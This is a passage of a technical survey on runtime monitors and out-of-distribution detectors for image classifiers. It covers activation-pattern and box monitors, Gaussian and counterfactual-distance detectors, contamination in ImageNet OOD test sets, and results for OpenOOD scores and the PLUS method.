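Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, tested such a monitor by leaving classes out of training. They trained a network on the first $k$ of a dataset's $n$ classes, then ran it on test pictures of all $n$, and repeated this for different values of $k$, starting from 2. They used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 and a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The networks' test accuracy on the known classes was 99% for digits, 91% to 99% for clothing, 71% to 95% for CIFAR-10 and 88% to 97% for signs, depending on $k$.

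Only some of the unseen classes in this experiment closely resemble the known ones. The first five Fashion-MNIST classes, used for training, are T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats. The other five are sandals, shirts, trainers, bags and ankle boots, and of these only shirts closely resemble anything in training. With CIFAR-10, the first five are aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, so the unseen dogs, horses and trucks each closely resemble a known class. Henzinger and colleagues report results for all unseen classes together, so a good figure for clothing could hide a bad one for shirts. They found that the order of the classes made no significant difference to the overall result.

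They first plotted the softmax probabilities for 1,000 pictures from each of three known clothing classes and 1,000 from an unseen one. Each picture is a point on a triangle, where a corner means complete certainty about one known class and the centre means an even split among the three. The known classes gathered at the corners or along the edges, and the unseen class tended to do the same.

A confidence threshold therefore has to be very high to reject much of the unseen class. The thresholds tested were 0.9 and 0.99, adjusted for the number of known classes. With two known classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so the 0.9 threshold was raised to 0.95. Thresholds still did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes.

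### Patterns of active neurons

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed checking which neurons are active. A neuron with a ReLU counts as on if it outputs a positive number and off if it outputs zero. For each class, the monitor stores the on/off patterns that correctly classified training pictures produce in a layer near the output. In operation, when the network predicts a class, the monitor compares the new pattern with those stored for that class and raises an alarm if none is close enough.

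Closeness here means Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only stored pattern is 001. If the monitor allows a distance of up to 1, it accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000. It rejects 111, which differs in two positions, and 110, which differs in all three.

A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so the monitor needs a compact way to store a large set of them. Cheng and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, which represent a set of bit strings as a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Looking up a pattern takes at most one question per neuron. The diagrams become impractical beyond roughly 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor can check just the neurons that most affect the predicted class's score. For traffic signs, they checked a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer and built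 a monitor only for the stop sign.

The paper illustrates the idea with a scooter that a network labels as a car, but its measurements come from pictures of known classes, so the results show how well the monitor finds ordinary mistakes. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the validation digits. For 10,000 digits, the reported percentages give the following counts.

| Distance allowed | Alarms | Alarms on misread digits | Share of the 119 misread digits caught |
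|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Allowing a larger distance makes each alarm more likely to indicate a mistake, but the monitor then misses most mistakes. The stop-sign monitor shows the same trade-off. At a distance of 0 it raised an alarm on 33% of pictures, and the network had misclassified a tenth of those. At a distance of 3 it raised an alarm on 4.6%, and the network had misclassified just over half of those. Cheng and colleagues suggest increasing the distance on validation pictures until an alarm is likely to mean a mistake. That procedure uses only known classes, so it cannot measure how many unseen classes the monitor would accept at the larger distance.

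On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron is activated, so values of 0.01 and 10 both count as on. Using several bits per neuron would record more, but the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 overview of perception monitors.

### Boxes around the known values

Henzinger and colleagues use the neurons' actual values. They run the training pictures through the trained network and, for each class, collect the values of a chosen layer on the pictures that the network classifies correctly. They then divide each class's values into clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, and they add centres until another one brings little improvement. For each cluster, they store the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron.

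For each new picture, the network predicts a class and the monitor checks whether the layer's values lie inside any of that class's boxes. If they do, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it replaces the prediction with "do not know".

Their worked example has a layer of two neurons. Four training pictures of one class produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for that class runs from the lowest to the highest value of each neuron, which gives [0.30, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51]. The box for the other class is [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. Suppose the network assigns four new pictures to the first class.

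| Values | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.40) | rejected | 0.40 is below 0.45 |
| (0.53, 0.48) | rejected | 0.53 is above 0.52, although a training picture lies only 0.01 away |
| (0.31, 0.51) | accepted | both values are in range, although the nearest training picture is 0.06 away |
| (0.02, 0.30) | rejected | the values fit the other class's box, but the network predicted the first class |

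Clustering can keep the empty corner around (0.31, 0.51) out of the boxes. If the algorithm puts (0.30, 0.45) in its own cluster, the box for the other three pictures shrinks to [0.38, 0.52] by [0.48, 0.51], and the monitor rejects (0.31, 0.51). But the lone picture's box is then a single point, so the monitor would reject almost any new picture of the same kind.

Clustering cannot help detect a near-neighbour class whose pictures produce values in the middle of the known ones, such as (0.41, 0.48). The box records only where values fell during training, not which other classes might produce them.

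A softmax threshold is a special case of this method. It is equivalent to a box on the output layer that limits the predicted class's probability to between 0.9 and 1 and does not restrict the other classes' probabilities. This may be why Henzinger and colleagues found no combination of softmax threshold and monitor that did better than their monitor alone.

### What the guarantees cover

Abstraction appeals to safety engineers because it supports definite statements. Cheng and colleagues offer what they call a "sure guarantee" that when their monitor reports an unseen pattern, no correctly classified training picture of the predicted class came within the allowed distance. They argue that this makes certification easier than a probability would, because road conditions will differ from any test set. However, an unseen pattern doesn't always mean that the network's answer is wrong. At a distance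 of 2, 41 of the 60 alarms on digits were for digits that the network had read correctly.

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their boxes. According to Proposition 1, the monitor always accepts the network's prediction for any input used to build the monitor, because each box contains the values it was built from.

Proposition 2 applies to boxes that have converged, meaning that no further picture of a known class would enlarge them. With such boxes, the monitor accepts every correct prediction, so it raises an alarm only when the input belongs to a new class or the network has misclassified a picture of a known one.

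A finite set of pictures cannot show that the boxes have converged, because the next picture might always fall just outside them. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training pictures per class, too few to bring the boxes close enough to convergence, so Henzinger and colleagues had to use larger clusters for them and widen every box by 10%.

More importantly for near-neighbour classes, neither proposition guarantees that the monitor will reject anything. Both still hold if the network classifies a shirt as a T-shirt and the shirt's values fall inside a T-shirt box. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that nothing follows about an input's class when its values lie inside a box, and suggest running another detector alongside. Convergence, the condition that removes false alarms, may even make new classes harder to detect, because extra training pictures can only enlarge a given box, leaving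 more room for a new class's values.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), by Chih-Hong Cheng, presents a monitor that is guaranteed not to raise false alarms over slightly altered training pictures. A slight change can switch a neuron on or off and so create a pattern that the monitor has never stored. Before storing a pattern, Cheng's method therefore calculates how far each neuron's value could move if the picture, or its features at an earlier layer, changed by up to a chosen amount $\Delta$. If a neuron at 0.1 could end up anywhere between −0.05 and 0.25, the monitor stores the pattern both with that neuron on and with it off. Three such neurons give eight patterns. The method also works with two bits per neuron, to record which of four intervals the value falls in.

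The resulting monitor provably raises no alarm for any input within $\Delta$ of a training picture, even if the input shows a new class. Because the calculation assumes the worst case, the monitor also accepts some patterns that no small disturbance would produce.

### Detection, speed and settings

In the held-out-class experiment, Henzinger and colleagues also tried to imitate convergence by building the boxes from the test pictures of known classes as well as the training pictures. False alarms disappeared, but Proposition 1 guarantees this because the boxes were built from the same pictures used to test for them. The result therefore does not show that boxes converge in practice. The effect on new classes is more informative, because detection often barely changed, which means that few pictures of those classes lay in the space the boxes had gained.

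The monitor is fast, taking 2 seconds for 10,000 digits while checking values in four layers, and less than a millisecond per picture on every dataset. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds on the digits with a single layer, and ran out of memory when Henzinger and colleagues tried it on a layer of 84 neurons. They report that building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the on/off monitor, but the 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds and is done only once, before deployment.

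A monitor that watches several layers accepts a picture only if every layer's values fit their boxes, so each extra layer can only add alarms. On MNIST, most of the additional alarms were correct. The last hidden layer was precise enough alone when the network had been trained on many digit classes, but no single layer matched the combination when it had been trained on few. A network needs few features to separate only two digits, and different layers may then retain different information about an unfamiliar one.

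Enlarging the boxes has the opposite effect. Widening the example box by 10% around its centre turns [0.30, 0.52] into about [0.29, 0.53], so the box now includes the picture at (0.53, 0.48). With five known and five unseen digits, an enlargement of 9% removed all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues took that figure from the test results, so a developer would have to choose the setting using other data. Pictures from new classes can also fall in the added space, where the monitor would not flag them.

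Other shapes did no better than boxes. Balls were too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons vary over different ranges. Octagons, which are boxes with their corners cut off, fit the data more tightly. But boxes on four layers caught more new digits than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

### Adding known mistakes

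The boxes described so far come only from pictures that the network classifies correctly. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also builds boxes from the training pictures that the network gets wrong. The monitor accepts a new picture if it fits only a box of correct predictions, reports "uncertainty" if it fits both kinds of box, and rejects it otherwise.

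In the paper's example, the pictures that a network correctly assigns to class 1 form two clusters, with boxes of about [0.08, 0.22] by [0.06, 0.16] and [0.69, 0.79] by [0.61, 0.71]. Two pictures of class 2 that the network misreads as class 1 lie between them, around (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4). A single box around all of class 1 would contain both mistakes, but separate boxes exclude them. Frequent uncertain verdicts are therefore a sign that the boxes are too coarse or that the network itself confuses the classes.

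Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on a digit network, with clothing as the unknown input. Clothing looks nothing like digits, yet the monitors accepted a very large number of clothing pictures when the boxes were coarse. Smaller clusters greatly reduced these misses. The best cluster size varied from digit to digit. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit network, but usually the fourth from last for a network trained on clothing. They found no general rule for predicting the best layer, which is a problem for a developer who has no examples of the new class to test with.

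### Bell curves instead of boxes

A box must include every training picture, so one odd picture can make it much larger. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (2021), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues avoided this by fitting a bell curve to each neuron's values for each class. A neuron's normal range is within two standard deviations of its mean, which covers about 95% of the values.

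When there are many neurons, they are rarely all in range at once. If 40 neurons varied independently, only 13% of pictures of known classes would pass a test that required all of them to be in range. The monitor therefore checks each neuron's value separately and accepts the picture if enough of them are in range.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the held-out-class experiment with both monitors, setting the number of votes so that false alarms stayed at a similar level. The bell-curve monitor mostly did as well as the box monitor or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. Both monitors' results depended heavily on the dataset and the number of classes the network knew. The approximate ranges below cover the two monitors together.

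| Dataset | Unseen-class pictures caught | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65% to 95% | up to 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% to 90% | 10% to 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% to 90% | 20% to 90% |
| Traffic signs | 85% to 98% | 10% to 60% |

As with the rare foxes, the false-alarm column depends partly on how common new classes are. When a network knows nine of the ten digits, only about a tenth of the test pictures show the unseen digit. Hashemi and colleagues say the occasional low detection and high false-alarm rates of both monitors are a problem for industrial use.

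They also measured individual layers on MNIST. The bell-curve monitor caught 45% of unseen digits when it watched the fifth layer and 74% when it watched the eighth, the closest to the output of those they tried. Watching layers five to eight together raised detection to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 6.4% to 9.8%.

If a class forms two separate clusters, the bell-curve monitor's single curve per neuron also covers the gap between them. To address this, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, clustered each class first, as the box monitor does, and then fitted bell curves within each cluster. They set every monitor to accept 90% of the known pictures that the network classified correctly. At that setting, a monitor that rejected pictures at random would catch 10% of any other group. The shares caught for a CIFAR-10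 network were as follows.

| Monitor | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Surface textures | Misread CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, no clusters | 3% | 19% | 4% | 5% |
| Bell curves, three clusters | 20% | 39% | 15% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance, no clusters | 25% | 57% | 12% | 24% |

Clustering clearly improved the bell curves, which had done worse than chance on three of the four groups. But the combined monitor missed four in five CIFAR-100 pictures. Plain Mahalanobis distance caught more of them, and adding clusters to it made it worse.

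Results were better for a network trained on German traffic signs. The combined monitor caught 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 63% of Chinese signs, up from 36% of those signs without clusters. Chinese signs share designs such as speed limits with the German ones, so it makes sense that they were harder to catch than photographs of animals and vehicles.

In their tests, watching only the most influential quarter of the neurons saved computation and made little difference to many results, but the share of CIFAR-100 pictures caught fell from 20% to 12%. Measuring the last hidden layer after its ReLU instead of before cut the share to 1%. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which probably removes much of what distinguishes the new pictures.

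### Asking a person for labels

A box gives only a yes or a no, so a picture just outside looks the same to the monitor as one far away. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced the verdict with a distance:

$$d(p, B) = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

Here $p$ holds the layer's values for the new picture, $c$ is the centre of a cluster, and $r_i$ is the radius of the cluster's box $B$ along neuron $i$. For each neuron, we divide the value's deviation from the centre by the radius, and the distance is the largest of these ratios. If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. If we take the middle of the earlier box as its centre, the picture at (0.53, 0.48) has a distance of 0.12/0.11, or about 1.1, and the one at (0.45, 0.40) has a distance of 0.08/0.03, or about 2.7. The monitor's initial threshold is 1, so it rejects both, but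 it now also reports that the second is much further out.

Lukina and colleagues built a system around this distance that learns new classes while it runs. When the monitor rejects a picture, a person supplies the correct label. If the network was right, the alarm was false. Once more than a tenth of the alarms are false, the system raises the threshold $d^*$ for the class concerned to

$$d^* + (d - d^*)\cdot\frac{s^*}{s}$$

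where $d$ is the distance of the wrongly rejected picture, $s$ is the number of labelled pictures of that class, and $s^*$ is a fixed number of samples. The more pictures the class already has, the less a single outlier moves the threshold.

If the network was wrong, the system adds the labelled picture to the training data. When a new class has enough pictures, usually 5% of the average number per original class (about 300 for MNIST), the system retrains a copy of the network to recognise the class and builds boxes for it.

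The experiments began with networks trained on about half the classes and limited the number of labels, for example to 3,000 for MNIST. The table gives the share of alarms that were correct. EMNIST is a larger set of handwritten characters with 47 classes.

| Dataset | Distance | Boxes | Softmax threshold | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% | 71% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
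| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 41% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% | 29% |
| EMNIST | 81% | 71% | 69% | 39% |

The distance did best on everything except traffic signs, where the simple softmax threshold did better. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, explains that signs have overlapping features, so once the monitor has learned most of them, a new sign can lie very close to one it already knows. This near-neighbour problem grows as the system learns, because every added class leaves less empty space for the remaining ones.

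These percentages do not count the new classes that a monitor misses. On EMNIST, the system learned 42 of the 47 classes with the distance monitor, and all 47 with boxes, the softmax threshold or even random alarms. With fewer false alarms, a person also had fewer pictures to label, and some classes never reached the required number.

Networks that learned new classes during operation were also less accurate than those trained on every class from the start. On CIFAR-10, the adapted network reached 54%, compared with 79%, although the gap on traffic signs was only one point. The experiments also assume that someone is always available to label pictures and that new classes appear often. If examples of a new class were rare, collecting 300 of them would take a long time, and the network would keep misclassifying that class in the meantime.

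Kueffner and colleagues tried to make the network itself easier to monitor. They retrained it with a loss that combines the usual classification loss $L_N$ with the distance loss $L_d$, which is the monitor's own distance for each training picture:

$$L = \alpha\beta L_d + (1-\alpha)L_N$$

The factor $\beta$ brings the two losses to the same scale, and $\alpha$ depends on the network's current accuracy. With a minimum accuracy of 90%, $\alpha$ is 0.9 when the network is perfect, 0.68 at 95% and zero at 90% or below, so training shifts back toward classification when accuracy drops. Reducing $L_d$ pulls the pictures of each known class closer together, which leaves more space between clusters.

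Detection improved mainly when there were several new classes, and classification accuracy stayed about the same. On traffic signs, the system went on to learn 42 of the 43 classes instead of 37, but the share of correct alarms remained at 67%. Tighter clusters help with a new sign that used to fall at the edge of a known class, but they don't make the network separate a sign that lands in the middle.

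### An 8 read as a 3

The methods above measure how far a picture is from known examples of the predicted class. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, instead measure the smallest change that would make the network give a different answer. They call the changed input a counterfactual. Their detector assumes that known pictures lie well inside the region of their class, while unfamiliar ones tend to lie near a boundary.

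For each class $y$ other than the predicted one $\hat{y}$, the method finds a counterfactual $CF(e(x),y)$, a point in feature space that the network assigns to $y$. It then averages the distances to these points:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \neq \hat{y}} \frac{\lVert CF(e(x),y) - e(x)\rVert}{\lVert e(x)-\mu\rVert}$$

$K$ is the number of known classes and $\mu$ is the average of the training features. Dividing by the distance to $\mu$ adjusts for how far out the picture lies overall. A low score means other answers are close by, so the detector rejects the picture. Finding the exact nearest counterfactual can be very slow, so Stoica and colleagues search the training pictures for one that the network assigns to the other class.

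With a small network trained on the digits 0 to 5, the detector had an AUROC of 89.2% and an FPR95 of 44.3% when tested on 6 to 9. A version of the same method for CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of only 5.7% on house numbers. The networks and data differ, but the results fit the usual pattern that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD ones.

One of the unseen digits was an 8, which the network read as a 3. An 8 has the shape of a 3 with the left side closed. In feature space, however, this 8 was nearer to training pictures of 2s than to any of the 3s. The predicted class can differ from the class of the nearest training pictures because the final layer weights some features more heavily than others, while the distance weights them all equally.

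Stoica and colleagues use such conflicts to explain an alarm. The system displays the 3s most similar to the 8 beside the most similar pictures from other classes, and a person can see that the 8 matches none of them. The search has already found these pictures, so showing them adds almost no computing time. The researchers have not yet tested the display with users.

The score is slower to compute than a box check. With 100 known classes, it takes 8.7 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 0.5 for a method that estimates the distance to the borders. Considering only 50 of the classes roughly halves the time and raises the FPR95 by 0.27%.

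The 8 was a favourable case for the detector because its features lay between those of two known digits. In the earlier experiment, the dogs' features lay among those of the cats. A picture whose features lie in the middle of a known class is as far from the borders as the class's own members, so its counterfactual distance would be just as large and the detector would accept it.

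## ImageNet's closest unseen classes: what detection scores achieve

Digit and traffic-sign networks are trained on few classes, and most other pictures look nothing like those classes. ImageNet classifiers are trained on a thousand, including over a hundred dog breeds, so almost any new animal or household object resembles a known class. This variety also makes it hard to collect test pictures that show none of the known classes, and researchers have often failed to.

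### Test sets that contained known classes

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built two test sets from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that arranges its classes in the WordNet tree. They took a cleaned version with about 11,000 classes, set aside ImageNet's own thousand, and added up the steps in the tree from each remaining class to every known one. The thousand classes with the smallest totals became SSB-hard, and the thousand with the largest became SSB-easy. AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on SSB-hard than on SSB-easy. Testing on 10,000 random unseen classes instead of 1,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points, so similarity to the known classes mattered far more than the number of unseen classes.

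The sum of the distances measures how close a class is to ImageNet as a whole, not whether it has a near neighbour there. A class two steps from one known class and 14 steps from the other 999 has a total of 13,988. A class 12 steps from all 1,000 has a total of 12,000, so it counts as harder even though no ImageNet class is close to it.

More seriously, many of the pictures show known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) looked through 400 random pictures from each common OOD set for ImageNet, leaving out unclear cases.

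| Test set | Pictures showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (wildlife) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. SSB includes rainbow lorikeets, for example, although ImageNet has a class for lorikeets. WordNet doesn't prevent this, because it lists "police dog" and "German shepherd" separately even though most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds. In other cases, a picture of an unseen class happens to include a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife.

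The better network can score worse on these pictures. One shows a flying fox, an unseen class, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, confidently recognised the oranges, and this counted as a failure to detect the unseen class. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

The contamination also limits the score a detector can reach on SSB-hard. If 41.6% of the pictures looked just like ordinary known ones, even an ideal detector would rank those correctly only half the time, so its AUROC would be 0.584 × 100 + 0.416 × 50, or about 79%. The real limit is probably higher, because a known object in the background is less typical than one in the centre.

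Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a clean and difficult test set requires someone to check every picture, and they did this for their own set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes, over half of them from Species and the rest mostly food, household objects and scenes. They displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each picture to help them remember the thousand known classes. They removed any picture that showed even part of a known object, and any doubtful case.

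They were equally strict about definitions. ImageNet's orangutan class has the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans from the unseen classes too, since the word "orangutan" covers both. The final set has 5,879 pictures. They looked for varied and challenging classes, so the set is not a random sample of what a classifier might be given.

### The OpenOOD protocol

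For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as the far-OOD sets. Its version of SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes. The images of known classes are ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 45,000 used for testing and 5,000 for tuning. The benchmark leaves ImageNet's training set unchanged, so researchers can test any published ImageNet network.

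Many detectors have adjustable settings, and earlier researchers often chose them on the test pictures, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN. OpenOOD sets aside 1,763 OpenImage-O pictures for tuning, whose classes do not appear in the test sets. It also requires that outliers used in training share no classes with the test sets. In the first version of the benchmark, some did, which turned detection of those classes into ordinary classification.

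### Scores from logits and features

The table gives five widely used scores, written so that a higher value means a more familiar picture. As before, $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and $e(x)$ denotes the features of picture $x$.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | how strongly the picture matches its best class |
| Energy | $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$ | how strongly it matches the known classes together |
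| Relative Mahalanobis | $-\min_c\,[d_c(x) - d_0(x)]$ | how much closer it is to one class than to the training data as a whole |
| Nearest neighbours | $-\lVert \hat{e}(x) - \hat{e}(x_{(k)}) \rVert$ | how close the $k$-th most similar training picture is |
| ViM | $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k) - \alpha\, r(x)$ | energy, minus a penalty for features outside the usual directions |

The first two use information that softmax discards. For example, a picture with logits (8, 2, 1) and one with logits (4, −2, −3) both get a softmax confidence of 99.7%, because the gaps between the logits are the same. Their energies are about 8 and 4. If known pictures usually have energies near 8, an energy threshold of 6 would reject the second picture, but no confidence threshold could separate the two. The discarded information helps because unfamiliar pictures tend to have shorter feature vectors, which generally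 give smaller logits.

Maximum logit also avoids some false alarms that softmax confidence raises when many classes are alike. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe this as an explanation for why softmax confidence does worse with large numbers of classes. A husky might get logits of 8 for husky, 8 for malamute and 1 for everything else combined. Its softmax confidence is only 50%, but its maximum logit is still 8 and its energy is 8.7.

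In the relative Mahalanobis score, $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $d_0$ is the squared distance to the average of all training pictures, using the covariance of the whole training set. A feature unrelated to the class adds about the same amount to both distances, so it mostly cancels out. This should reduce the earlier problem of 99 irrelevant features hiding a difference in one useful feature.

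Nearest-neighbour detection divides each feature vector by its length, giving $\hat{e}$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training picture $x_{(k)}$. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that classes follow bell curves. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, finds the directions in which the training features vary most. It then computes $r(x)$, the length of the part of a picture's feature vector that lies outside these directions, multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$ to match the scale of the logits, and uses the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class.

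### Results on three networks

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, report results for 18 scores on OpenOOD's three standard ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives the AUROC on near-OOD pictures, then on far-OOD pictures.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
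| Maximum logit | 68.3 / 83.5 | 76.5 / 89.6 | 75.7 / 84.8 |
| Energy | 62.4 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 89.5 | 73.2 / 81.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0 / 92.6 | 76.7 / 86.2 | 78.2 / 92.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9 / 90.7 | 68.6 / 90.3 | 71.4 / 89.2 |
| ViM | 77.0 / 92.9 | 72.0 / 92.6 | 75.3 / 93.3 |

Softmax confidence (MSP) reaches 74% to 77% on near-OOD pictures and 85% to 86% on far-OOD ones. Several newer scores do much better on far-OOD pictures, but the gain usually shrinks or disappears on near-OOD ones. With the ResNet-50, ViM is 7 points above MSP on far-OOD pictures and 4 points below it on near-OOD ones. Relative Mahalanobis on the ViT is an exception, gaining about 6.5 points on both. Relative Mahalanobis is also the only score in the table that beats MSP on near-OOD pictures for all three networks.

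Shin and Kim's explanation resembles the familiarity hypothesis: near-OOD pictures activate the features typical of the predicted class, while far-OOD pictures mostly don't. Results also differ widely between the two sets in the near-OOD average. Relative Mahalanobis on the ViT reaches 87.2% on NINCO and 72.8% on SSB-hard, and contamination could explain part of that gap.

NINCO's per-class results show how such averages break down for particular near neighbours. The best combination Bitterwolf and colleagues tested was Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Their FPR95 is the share of unseen-class images that the detector misses. It was 84% for donuts, which the network mostly called bagels; 98% for Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions; and 69% for spaghetti bolognese, which it took for carbonara.

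Shin and Kim use OpenOOD's convention, so their FPR95 is the share of known-class pictures wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of unseen-class pictures. For MSP on the ResNet-50, it is 66% on near-OOD pictures.

A simple change to the features can matter as much as the choice of score. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that ordinary Mahalanobis scores depend heavily on the length of the feature vector, so OOD pictures with short feature vectors can go undetected. Dividing every vector by its length before computing the distances largely solved this. On Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, the change raised the Mahalanobis detection result from 55.4% to 74.7% on near-OOD pictures and from 74.1% to 95.1% on far-OOD ones. On the ViT, it added less than one point to the near-OOD result.

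Normalising features can change which score performs better. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearest neighbours outperformed its Mahalanobis method on every OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 results show the same order when the Mahalanobis features keep their original length, with 68.6% for nearest neighbours and 55.4% for Mahalanobis distance. But nearest-neighbour detection already normalises its features, and Mahalanobis distance scores higher than nearest neighbours when its features are normalised too.

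### PLUS: measuring deviations within a class

Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, adds a second measurement to an existing score, checking whether the features that led the network to predict a class have values typical of that class.

The method first divides each feature vector by its length and trains a sparse autoencoder on the known pictures. This small network reconstructs each vector as a combination of at most 32 directions from a dictionary of 6,144.

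For each class, PLUS then finds the 16 directions that the class's training pictures activate most strongly on average. The set is fixed for each class because two pictures of the same class usually share only a few active directions and would otherwise have no common axes for comparison. A standard calculation turns the 16 directions into perpendicular axes, the columns of a matrix $Q_c$. PLUS ignores everything outside the 16-dimensional subspace that these axes span.

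Next, PLUS computes the average position $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class within its subspace, from up to 300 training pictures. When the network assigns a new picture to class $\hat{y}$, the measurement is

$$q(x) = (u - \mu_{\hat{y}})^{\top}\, \Sigma_{\hat{y}}^{-1}\, (u - \mu_{\hat{y}}), \qquad u = Q_{\hat{y}}^{\top}(\hat{e}(x) - b)$$

where $b$ is a constant vector from the autoencoder. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class, which Shin and Kim call whitened. If the network calls a donut a bagel, PLUS therefore measures the donut's deviations against how much bagels vary, not how much known classes vary on average.

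The small subspace makes it practical to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. The ViT has 768 features, so a full covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from the roughly 1,200 training pictures of one ImageNet class. A covariance matrix in the 16-dimensional subspace has only 136 distinct entries.

Finally, PLUS orients the existing score and $q$ so that higher means more suspicious, puts them on the same scale, and adds them, giving $q$ half the weight of the existing score. To put them on the same scale, it subtracts each one's average over correctly classified validation pictures and divides by its standard deviation. If a donut is 0.5 standard deviations above average on the existing score and 3 above on $q$, its total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Shin and Kim fixed the weight in advance and used it for every network.

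PLUS improved the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 scores on all seven networks tested. MSP rose by 3 to 5 points on the three main networks, and relative Mahalanobis by 1.5 to 4. Far-OOD results mostly improved too, and no score lost more than 1.8 points on any far-OOD set. Most of the losses were on Textures, whose close-ups of surfaces differ little from the predicted class within that class's subspace. The extra calculation takes at most 0.2% of the time the network needs to process an image.

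Shin and Kim changed one part of PLUS at a time to find the source of its gain, using Mahalanobis distance on normalised features as the existing score. On the ResNet-50, that score had a near-OOD AUROC of 74.7% alone and 78.2% with PLUS. The AUROC fell to 74.5% with 16 random directions and to 74.8% with each class's own directions but one covariance shared by all classes, so the gain required both the class's own directions and its own covariance. The autoencoder was less important. Replacing it with a standard method for finding the directions in which each class varies most gave slightly better results on both transformers, though worse results on the ResNet-50.

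The best combinations with PLUS reached 81.3% to 81.6% on the three networks, so they still misranked nearly one in five pairs of one known and one near-OOD picture. Catching 95% of near-OOD pictures meant rejecting 61% to 63% of known ones. PLUS also cannot detect a donut whose values on all 16 axes are typical of bagels.

Some of the improvement may also come from contaminated pictures. SSB-hard counts a rainbow lorikeet as unseen, so a detector scores higher if it rejects the bird for its unusual colours, even when the network correctly calls it a lorikeet. Adding PLUS to normalised Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet-50 raised AUROC by 6.0 points on SSB-hard but by only 1.1 on the clean NINCO. For MSP on the ViT, however, the gains were 4.7 and 4.5 points, so contamination can't explain all of the improvement.

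### Accuracy on known classes

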